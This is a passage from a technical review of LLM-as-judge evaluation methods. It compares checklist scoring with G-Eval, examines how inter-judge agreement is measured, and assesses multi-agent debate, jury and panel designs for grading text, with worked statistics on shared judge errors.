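Lee and colleagues do not say whether they measured CheckEval's agreement on final scores or on individual yes-or-no answers, but their results are consistent with individual answers. For groundedness with the small models, CheckEval's α and κ are both 0.0218. If they had used 360 final scores from each of three judges, the formula above would give an α of 0.0227. The groundedness checklist has 26 questions, so each judge gives 9,360 answers, and with that many the gap between α and κ is too small to show after rounding. Calculating agreement for each question and then averaging would leave the same gap as using final scores, because each question has only 360 answers per judge. The researchers therefore seem to have pooled all the answers.

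G-Eval's κ measures agreement on final scores, while the checklist figure measures agreement on individual answers. Suppose two judges each answer "no" to 2 of 20 questions, but not to the same two. They agree on only 80% of the answers, yet both give the text a score of 0.90. If one judge answers "yes" to all 20 and the other to 19, they agree on 95% of the answers but give different scores.

Pooling can also produce agreement that is unrelated to the quality of the texts. Suppose a checklist has two questions, and both judges answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second for every text. The pooled κ is 1, because the judges always agree and half the answers are "yes". But both judges give every text a score of 0.5, so the scores don't distinguish good texts from bad ones.

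In the Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge three AI research assistants on ResearcherBench's yes-or-no criteria. The judges gave the same answer 78.5% of the time (κ = 0.53). They ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini was more lenient, giving OpenAI's system an average score of 0.77 compared with Sonnet's 0.62. The judges disagreed more often on criteria about critical analysis (27.9%) than on those about listing items or depth (14% to 15%).

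A developer who wants scores that do not depend on the judge should therefore measure agreement on the final scores as well as on the answers, because the final scores determine how the systems compare. Measuring agreement on the answers shows which questions judges answer differently.

### Converting G-Eval's scores to pass or fail

Some of CheckEval's advantage could come from having only two possible answers. Fleiss' κ counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, so a high value is harder to get on a scale of 1 to 5. To test this, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's scores to pass or fail. They tried counting the middle score as a fail and as a pass, and the choice made little difference. The table gives κ with the middle score as a fail.

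| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval, pass/fail | SummEval: CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval, pass/fail | Topical-Chat: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Small | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Three closest to human ratings | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On SummEval, the conversion removes about a third of the gap over all 12 judges. The rest is too large for the number of possible scores to explain, although pooling the answers may explain part of it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a large gap remains in every group of models. That does not hold for κ on Topical-Chat, where the two methods are nearly equal for the GPT models, the small models and the three judges closest to human ratings.

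Two other results need no conversion because G-Eval already gives a 0 or 1. On groundedness, G-Eval had the higher κ for the large models (0.73 against 0.63) and the GPT models (0.69 against 0.61), while CheckEval had the higher κ for the medium models. On QAGS, which tests factual consistency, CheckEval had the higher κ over all 12 judges on both sets of news summaries (0.41 against 0.36 and 0.34 against 0.29). When both methods use yes-or-no answers, the checklist's advantage is much smaller than 0.45, and sometimes negative.

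G-Eval's low agreement may also be partly due to its use of older judges. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim ran G-Eval's SummEval prompts with five current judges and found an α of 0.541. Their α gives credit for near misses on the 1-to-5 scale, so it can't be compared directly with Lee and colleagues' κ of 0.19. But it shows that different models can now agree fairly well on single overall scores.

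### Dependence on the judge model

Lee and colleagues also measured how much the correlation with human ratings varied across the 12 judges. On SummEval, the standard deviation of Spearman's ρ was 0.10 for G-Eval and 0.04 for CheckEval (variances of 0.0100 and 0.0019). On Topical-Chat, it was about 0.15 for G-Eval and 0.07 for CheckEval. Choosing a judge was therefore less risky with a checklist.

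Without the three judges that had the weakest G-Eval results (Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o), the standard deviation across the remaining judges on SummEval is about 0.05 for G-Eval and 0.04 for CheckEval. The checklist seems to have improved the results of judges that did badly with the original prompt, and it made little difference to the spread among the rest. It is still useful to a developer who has no human ratings and cannot tell whether a judge does badly with the original prompt.

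### High agreement without better accuracy

CheckEval's results show that judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. The next table lists κ across all 12 judges and the number of judges whose correlation with the SummEval experts improved.

| Dimension | G-Eval κ | CheckEval κ | Judges closer to the experts with CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.27 | 0.42 | 12 of 12 |
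| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.07 | 0.44 | 11 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3 of 12 |

Relevance had the highest agreement and the largest gain, yet G-Eval correlated better with the experts for 9 of the 12 judges. Even the small models had a κ of 0.67 on the relevance questions, compared with 0.08 on coherence.

Pooling answers to different questions may explain part of this. One relevance question asks whether the summary uses the same terminology as the source, and most summaries that copy from the article will pass. Another asks whether it covers all critical points, and many short summaries will fail. If judges agree mainly on which questions most summaries pass, κ will be high even if they disagree about which summaries are better. In Han and Kim's study, where the judges gave one overall score for relevance, α on the development data was 0.47, compared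 with 0.61 for coherence and 0.76 for consistency.

Three human annotators answered the same relevance questions for 100 summaries, and their κ was 0.53. The three large models had a κ of 0.88 on the full dataset. When Lee and colleagues combined the three people and three models into one group of six, κ was 0.49. They describe this as high agreement between people and models, but the average hides a difference between the two groups. A group of six has 15 pairs, of which 3 are two people, 3 are two models and 9 are one of each. If the models agreed as well on these 100 summaries as on the full dataset, and everyone answered "yes" about equally often, the mixed pairs would need an average κ of only about 0.35 to produce the overall figure:

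(15 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.53 − 3 × 0.88)/9 = 0.35

This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the models agreed with each other much more than with the people.

### How judges come to share errors

Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and half the correct answers are "yes". If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, for a κ of 0.36. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree every time and κ is 1, even though their accuracy is still 80%.

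Low agreement between two judges is more informative than high agreement. If they disagree on 30% of the questions, and each question has one correct answer, at least one judge is wrong every time they disagree, so their average accuracy cannot be above 85%. A developer can therefore use disagreement to reject a pair of judges as too inaccurate, but agreement alone does not show that either judge is right.

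Judge models can make the same errors for several reasons. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *CalibratedRubric*, a paper on selecting grading criteria, that judges share training data and conventions, which can inflate their apparent consensus. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that judges often wrote detailed critiques but based their scores on the same surface features.

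A badly worded criterion can also mislead several judges in the same way. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested this criterion on a response that was only a follow-up question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed it, even though Haiku correctly explained that the response should fail.

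A checklist is another influence that judges share, since they all receive the same questions. For the summary about the guard's fall, a developer might ask whether it names the tourist who filmed the incident. Every competent judge would give the same answer. But if the experts consider the name padding, the question lowers every judge's scores for better summaries.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among 42 LLM judges with agreement among people on texts in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between people. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

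Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge and a separate human rater with the average rating of the same two people, because comparing the judges with a more reliable panel average would have given them an advantage. A developer can do the same with three human ratings per text.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a criterion is unclear, rewriting it might make them agree more with each other and with people. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They made 129,770 requests, using 400 SummEval summaries, 1,000 HealthBench items and the 360 Topical-Chat responses. Before the main experiment, they recorded their hypotheses and tests in version control, but not in an external registry.

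Their procedure used no human ratings:

1. Opus 5.5 split the instructions for each SummEval and Topical-Chat dimension into a list of criteria. HealthBench already had separate ones.
2. On a fifth of the data, all five judges marked each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable.
3. For each criterion, the researchers counted how often each of the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed. They selected the most disputed criteria, up to half of those in each dimension and never more than five.
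4. Opus rewrote each selected criterion after seeing the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the researchers added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

The judges then gave overall scores to the remaining data. Opus rewrote 23 of the 75 criteria. Any edit that adds examples might increase agreement, so the researchers also applied the same procedure to 23 criteria chosen at random from those they had not selected. This control tests whether the choice of criteria matters.

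The table gives the nine main comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The measure of agreement with humans is Kendall's τ for SummEval, Spearman's ρ for Topical-Chat and macro F1 for HealthBench. Macro F1 averages how well the judges identify passes and how well they identify fails.

| Dataset | α, rewritten against original | α, rewritten against control | Human agreement, rewritten against original |
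|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim had decided in advance to count a change in α only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The changes on SummEval met this standard in both comparisons, so rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another. But Han and Kim detected no change in the judges' agreement with the experts. The interval still allows a small gain or loss, and they did not test whether the two versions were equivalent.

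HealthBench and Topical-Chat did not meet the standard for α, and neither showed a significant change in human agreement. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correction for the nine tests. The procedure also could have only a limited effect there, because the five rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the test items. On Topical-Chat, the judges already agreed well on several dimensions.

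Presenting the original instructions as a list, without rewriting them, slightly lowered α on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358), and slightly raised it on Topical-Chat (from 0.659 to 0.663). The judges still gave one overall score, so this does not test CheckEval's method of adding up answers. It suggests that breaking a dimension into parts is not enough by itself to make current judges agree.

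On SummEval, the control edits left α almost unchanged, at 0.572, but gave the highest τ with the experts, 0.516, compared with 0.494 for the disputed criteria. A developer who chose between these versions by inter-judge agreement would have picked the one that agreed less with humans. Agreement with humans was higher with the control edits on all three datasets, although every interval included zero.

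Han and Kim suggest that the editor could not know which reading of an unclear criterion the experts meant, so it could choose a clear reading that all the judges followed but the experts did not share. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what the criteria should mean. Their advice is consistent with the RAGTruth experiment by Asgari and colleagues, where human labels helped correct an overly strict checklist.

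The panel limits how widely the result applies, because three of the five judges were Claude models and a Claude model did the rewriting. On SummEval, the Claude judges had an average weighted κ of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.58 for three small judges from different companies. Differences in model size may explain some of that gap.

### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

There is also evidence that agreement can be a useful signal. Instead of rewriting disputed criteria, Chen and colleagues removed them. Their method counts how many texts all the judges agree on for each criterion, then calculates:

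measurability = (1 + texts with full agreement)/(2 + all texts)

Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of texts keeps measurability from being extreme when there are few texts. If the judges agree on 17 of 18 texts, measurability is 18/20 = 0.90. If they agree on 12, it is 13/20 = 0.65. At the strictest setting, the researchers kept only criteria with a measurability of at least 0.80 and took the majority verdict on each.

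On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the method raised κ between the judges' majority and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. With a looser threshold of 0.50, κ was 0.661. The method needs at least three judges, because with two it adds nothing to pairwise agreement.

The gain comes partly from testing fewer criteria. The two κ values cover different sets of criteria, and the removed ones may include some that are important but hard to judge. In a finance benchmark, the same filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria for decision-support tasks. Agreement there rose from 0.851 to 0.971, but the reference labels came from language models, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.

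Measurability also correlated only weakly with how well the legal criteria matched the human labels (0.127, compared with 0.589 and 0.558 on two sets of finance tasks with model-written labels). All the judges were more lenient than people, marking 55.6% to 62.9% of the legal criteria as met, compared with 47.1%. A filter based on agreement cannot detect an error that all the judges make. It works best for removing criteria that the judges apply inconsistently, and the developer still has to check whether the remaining criteria cover what matters.

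Greater agreement is not always the right aim. When Song and colleagues gave judges criteria based on expert knowledge, agreement rose by 22% in education and 27% in academic subjects, but fell in subjective fields. The researchers attribute the fall to real differences of opinion that generic criteria had hidden.

### Yes-or-no criteria with human raters

Studies with human raters help show whether yes-or-no questions are easier for people as well as models to answer consistently, or only make models agree more. Researchers have used CheckEval for essays, creative writing and health, and Lee and colleagues cite *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) as the health example. Two other studies report figures for people and models on the same criteria.

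*BLUEX v2* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two reviewers and a judge model called Sabiá each gave yes-or-no verdicts on 200 criteria. The reviewers agreed on 94.5% of them, for a κ of 0.82. The judge's κ was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, and its most common error was to accept something the reviewers had rejected. People can therefore apply such criteria very consistently, at least on exam answers, but the judge agreed with the reviewers less than they agreed with each other.

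*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared yes-or-no grading with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Macro F1 between judges and people was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no grading and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. But random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three, so much of the 20-point difference could come from having fewer labels.

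In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 graduate students and several models rated 150 items on three scales. The models' ratings matched the students' most closely on the scale from 0 to 5, so fewer levels are not always better.

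## Judging with several agents, by debate or by vote

When judges make different mistakes, a majority can outvote the one that is wrong. If the judges debate before they vote, the debate may reveal a flaw that one of them missed, but it may also spread one judge's mistake to the rest. Debate systems are usually compared with ChatEval, from 2023.

### How ChatEval works

Every agent in a ChatEval debate is a copy of the same model with the same prompt template, which has blanks for a role description and the discussion so far. For the FairEval questions, the prompt contains a question and two answers, with instructions to give each answer one score from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The instructions also include discussing the answers with other referees before making a final judgement.

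Chan and colleagues wrote five roles for the agents: a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist and a scientist. The critic checks the writing and questions the other agents' judgements, while the news author looks for consistency with the original article.

The agents can exchange messages in three ways:

- One-by-one: the agents speak in a fixed order, and each reads everything said before its turn.
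- Simultaneous talk: the agents all write at once and read each other's messages only before the next turn, so the speaking order has no effect.
- Simultaneous talk with a summariser: another model condenses each turn's messages, and the agents read the summary.

Suppose a critic and a news author grade the summary about the guard's fall, one after the other. The critic gives it a 4 for relevance. The news author reads the critic's reasons, objects that the summary makes it sound as if the tourist fell, and gives it a 2. In the second turn, the critic reads this objection and lowers its score to 3, while the news author keeps its score at 2. The final score is the mean of their last scores, 2.5.

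This example uses ChatEval's default settings of two agents and two turns, which take four model calls. ChatEval decides pairwise comparisons by majority vote, and two agents that disagree leave no majority, so an odd number of agents is safer.

### ChatEval's results

Chan and colleagues compared the debate with a single agent that used the same template without the role and discussion. Both methods corrected for position bias. The table gives accuracy on FairEval and Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat, averaged over four dimensions.

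| Test | Model | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | ChatGPT | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| FairEval | GPT-4 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| Topical-Chat | ChatGPT | 0.544 | 0.552 |
| Topical-Chat | GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.684 |

On FairEval's 80 questions, debate produced a net gain of five correct verdicts with ChatGPT and two with GPT-4. An accuracy of 60% on 80 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/80) = 0.055, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way.

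That interval is too wide for comparing the two methods, because both judged the same questions. A sign test uses only the questions where one method was right and the other wrong. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if debate were equally likely to help or hurt. In the best case for ChatGPT, debate corrected five verdicts and reversed no correct ones, which gives a probability of 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06. If it corrected ten and reversed five correct ones, the probability is 0.30. In the best case for GPT-4, debate corrected two and reversed no correct ones, which gives 2 × 0.5² = 0.50. Neither gain could reach significance at the usual 5% level.

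On Topical-Chat, GPT-4's correlation with debate rose from 0.532 to 0.630 for naturalness, from 0.591 to 0.619 for coherence and from 0.734 to 0.765 for engagingness, but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for groundedness. Nearly all the average gain came from naturalness, since the other three dimensions improved by an average of only 0.002. ChatGPT's correlations moved in the opposite direction on three of the four dimensions, falling for naturalness and coherence and rising for groundedness. These results don't clearly show that debate helps models judge any particular quality.

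Chan and colleagues also report that ChatEval improved the average correlation by 16.3%, a figure that other work often quotes. That improvement is over G-Eval's 0.588. A single ChatEval agent reached 0.658, so most of the improvement came without debate. Debate raised the single agent's correlation by 0.026, or 4%.

### Roles, speaking order and extra turns

Chan and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, using ChatGPT on the FairEval questions. When both agents had the same generic role, accuracy was 53.8%, the same as with a single agent. One likely reason is that they ran the models at temperature 0, where two copies with nearly the same prompt tend to write nearly the same thing.

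With three agents, the one-by-one format reached 60% accuracy and both forms of simultaneous talk reached 55%, a difference of four questions. In ChatEval's later tests of more combinations of agents and turns, the best accuracy for each format was between 60.0% and 62.5%, so speaking in order may have no real advantage.

Adding roles raised accuracy to 62.5% with three and four agents, but accuracy fell with five. Extra turns did not consistently improve it. Chan and colleagues suspect that the growing discussion makes the prompt too long for the model to use well.

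In an example from one paper, three agents compare two answers about coping with stress. One agent prefers the more detailed answer, another points out that the other answer is more concise, and they eventually call a tie, which matches the human label. The discussion raised a point that the first agent had not mentioned, but agents that tend to agree with each other could also have ended with a tie.

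### A devil's advocate

If agents agree too easily, a developer can instruct one of them to object. Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024), in *DEBATE*, took this approach with three agents called the Commander, the Scorer and the Critic:

1. The Commander sends the task to the Scorer, which gives a score and its reasons.
2. The Commander forwards these to the Critic, whose prompt tells it to play devil's advocate and criticise the score as much as possible.
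3. The Scorer reads the criticism and gives a new score.
4. The exchange continues until the Critic reports no issue or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds. The Scorer's latest score is final.

The researchers ran the baselines themselves and could not reproduce G-Eval's published results. The table gives the average Spearman correlations they found with GPT-4.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
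|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.533 | 0.623 |
| ChatEval | 0.528 | 0.653 |
| Three agents, neutral critic | 0.507 | 0.649 |
| Three agents, devil's advocate | 0.597 | 0.729 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in the Critic's instructions. Replacing the neutral instructions raised the correlation by 0.090 on SummEval and 0.080 on Topical-Chat. With a neutral critic, three agents did worse than G-Eval's single prompt on SummEval, so having more agents was not enough to beat it. The correlation improved with up to four rounds of debate and fell slightly with five.

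One published debate helps explain the gain. Human raters gave a lower-case SummEval summary a 5 for fluency, while G-Eval gave it a 1 and the version with a neutral critic gave it a 2. After the devil's advocate Critic argued that the errors were minor and did not affect understanding, the Scorer raised its score to 5. The Critic corrected an overly strict reading of the instructions, a problem that also affected other judges on SummEval.

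A critic that challenges every score can also overturn accurate ones. The devil's advocate version gave 7.7% of SummEval summaries the lowest fluency score, compared with 0.6% for human raters. Kim and colleagues did not compare their system with a G-Eval prompt containing the same warning against harsh scores. Such a prompt might have corrected the score in the lower-case example without a debate.

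In *CourtEval* (2025), a grader scores a text, a critic challenges the score, a defender argues for it, and the grader then scores the text again. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on SummEval and Topical-Chat.

### Advocates, a jury and a stopping rule

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) organises pairwise judging like a trial. Advocates argue for each answer, and a judge scores their arguments on six criteria. A jury of agents, each with a persona such as a retired ethics professor or a social worker, then reads the anonymised transcript and votes. If the vote is tied, the judge's scores determine the winner.

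D3 has two versions. In the one-round version, three advocates write separate defences of each answer, and the system combines them. In the multi-round version, one advocate per answer responds to the judge's feedback and the opponent's arguments. The debate stops when the gap between the two answers' scores settles or when it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens.

With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the one-round version of D3 was 85.1% accurate on MT-Bench and the multi-round version was 86.3% accurate, compared with 72.5% for a single judge and 78.2% for ChatEval. Results on two other benchmarks were similar, with D3 leading ChatEval by about 7 to 9 points.

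D3's advantage over ChatEval was much smaller with Llama 3 70B, an open model. On 100 MT-Bench questions, D3's one-round version reached 73.9%, compared with 73.1% for ChatEval and 68.3% for a single judge.

By the second round, 58% of the debates had stopped, and making debates continue past that point changed only 6% of verdicts. This fits ChatEval's finding that extra turns add little. However, the score gap has a weakness as a stopping signal, because the judge is told in one prompt to give feedback that will make the scores diverge in later rounds. A growing gap may therefore reflect that instruction rather than a real difference in quality.

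Harrasse and colleagues also tested how much the size of the jury and the personas contributed:

| Jury | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

The researchers conclude that the number of jurors matters most and that personas add a smaller gain. Personas helped mainly on subjective tasks such as writing and roleplay, where accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.9%. On objective tasks such as coding and maths, it rose only from 80.1% to 80.6%.

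The table does not show how much the debate itself helped. A single juror without a persona has the same accuracy and Cohen's κ as the baseline judge, which saw no debate. Either the table lists the same results twice and has no row for a single juror who read a debate, or reading the debate did not change that juror's accuracy or κ.

Voting alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement from one juror with a persona to five. The five jurors agreed with each other on 89.5% of verdicts, so a pair disagreed 10.5% of the time. Voting corrects the most errors for a given amount of disagreement when the jury splits three to two, with two jurors wrong. In such a split, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree. Voting can therefore raise accuracy above the average juror's by at most:

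10.5 × (2/5)/(6/10) = 7.0 points

The reported gain is 10.3 points. If the figures come from comparable questions, the jurors on the panel must have been individually more accurate than the single juror in the table. The debate may have helped them, but testing this properly would require five jurors who vote without reading any arguments.

Harrasse and colleagues also argue mathematically that using several advocates for each answer makes it easier to distinguish a better answer from a worse one. Their model scores each answer by its strongest defence, and their proof assumes that extra attempts help the better answer more, which is not always true. Suppose every defence earns either 10 or 20 points, and the chance of earning 20 is 80% for the better answer and 50% for the worse one. With one advocate each, the expected scores are 18 and 15, a gap of 3 points. With the best of three advocates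 each, they are 19.92 and 18.75, and the gap shrinks to 1.17.

### Discussion only after disagreement

*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces adversarial debate with cooperation. Several models first grade the text independently, each giving a confidence level and reasons. The process ends if they agree; otherwise they discuss the text for up to three rounds, and a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decides any unresolved cases.

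Unlike ChatEval, CollabEval uses a panel of different models: Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The table compares CollabEval with the best single judge reported for each test. For SummEval, accuracy is the share of scores that exactly match the human score.

| Test | CollabEval | Best single judge reported |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval relevance | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| SummEval coherence | 40.4% | 38.9% |
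| SummEval fluency | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| SummEval consistency | 48.2% | 55.9% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Arena human preferences | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The gains are small, and on consistency CollabEval did much worse than Mistral Large alone. The two Arena tests used 1,000 pairs each, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, larger than either gain. The published results also leave out one of the four panel models in each test, such as Mistral Large for relevance and coherence, so the best single judge may have been better than the best one reported.

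The researchers did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, so some of the gain could come from giving the hardest cases to a stronger model.

Discussion again brought little improvement after the first round. For relevance, accuracy was 49.4% with at most one round, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three. Qian and colleagues also found that cooperative discussion did better than adversarial debate on all four SummEval dimensions. This differs from DEBATE's finding that stronger criticism helps, but the two systems used different models and measures.

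### How debate can make a judge worse

A critic can correct wrong verdicts, but it can also overturn right ones. Suppose a judge chooses between two answers and is right with probability p. During the debate, it changes a wrong verdict with probability a and a right verdict with probability b. Its accuracy afterwards is:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If the judge starts at 70% accuracy, the critic could spoil 70 of every 100 verdicts and fix only 30. To improve accuracy, it must overturn wrong verdicts at more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the rate at which it overturns right ones. A critic that overturns 20% of both reduces accuracy to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The required ratio rises with the judge's initial accuracy.

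*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate makes judges more biased. In the paper's version of ChatEval, one agent gave a verdict, a critic responded, and the first agent could then keep or change its verdict. The tests used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from the CALM-Alignment dataset.

The researchers changed each prompt in a way that should not affect the verdict and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, made one answer longer without improving it, or added a statement that most people preferred one answer. In a fourth test, they asked the judge to reason about the question before comparing the answers. The table shows the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same after the swap.

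| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round for every pair of models on all four tests, and later rounds generally did not restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself, consistency fell from 74.6% to 68.7% on the test that lengthened one answer and from 74.8% to 72.1% on the test that mentioned a majority opinion in the prompt. The choice of critic also made a large difference. On the swap test, R1-Distilled-Qwen lost 1.8 points with Llama as its critic and 17.8 points with DeepSeek-V3.

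These results measure consistency, not accuracy. The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree, so verdicts probably changed more often than they would have with a neutral critic. A debate also generates more text than a single verdict, so some of the drop could be random variation. A developer can check this by running the same debate twice with the same prompt. The fourth test is also hard to interpret, because a judge that changes its verdict after reasoning about the question may be correcting a mistake.

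D3 had the opposite result on position bias. Its consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 81.7% with one juror and no persona to 94.8% with five jurors who had personas. In D3, each answer has its own advocates and several jurors vote, whereas in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, one critic opposed whichever verdict the judge gave first. The structure of the debate may therefore matter more than whether the agents debate.

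### A meta-judge

A meta-judge reads several independent verdicts and decides the result without a debate. Ma and colleagues tested one version that chose the best verdict and another that wrote its own. They shuffled the verdicts so that the order would not always favour the same judge.

Overall, the meta-judge was slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by no more than 2%. Groups of two judges did worse than larger groups. When GPT-4o-mini had verdicts from four models and wrote its own, its consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on CALM-Alignment. It did not improve similarly on the other three tests.

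The researchers also added a model modified with PINE, a method that prevents the order of the answers from affecting the output. When this model acted as the critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose to 83.1% after three rounds of debate, compared with 79.3% alone. Llama 3.3 70B improved during the debate on CALM-Alignment but reached only 78.8%, below its 82.3% without debate. Adding the same model to the meta-judge's group made little difference because the meta-judge did not favour its verdicts.

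### Why different errors matter more than more judges

Having judges vote separately prevents them from persuading one another, but it helps only when they make different errors. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

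If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is right only when every judge is right, which is still 70% of the time. The table shows what happens with more judges.

| Judges, each 70% accurate | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 70.0% |

Three judges with independent errors do better than nine equally accurate judges with identical errors. In real panels, the judges' errors usually fall somewhere between independent and identical.

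Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where a panel of nine models from seven families falls. The measure starts by recording whether each judge is right or wrong on every item. The correlation between two judges' records is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they make the same errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

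On MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, each judge decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, five judges would give 1.95, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.1 would give 2.5, more than the full panel of nine.

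The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member on MNLI and three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task as MNLI but different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
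| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, but finding that judge requires labelled data. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a developer who chose one at random would score, on average, 4.5 points below the panel.

The choice of baseline may explain some of the more favourable results for panels. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. According to Kohli, that study compared panels with the average individual judge, and a panel can beat the average judge without beating the best one.

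Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong more often than independent errors would predict. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable alternative readings, because the human label is the majority choice of 100 annotators, who were sometimes closely divided. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

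Choosing models from different companies did not remove the correlation, which averaged about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.389 between models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair, at 0.603. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. Removing Gemini raised the full panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the average member.

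Giving more weight to the more accurate judges also helped little, raising accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason before answering increased the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

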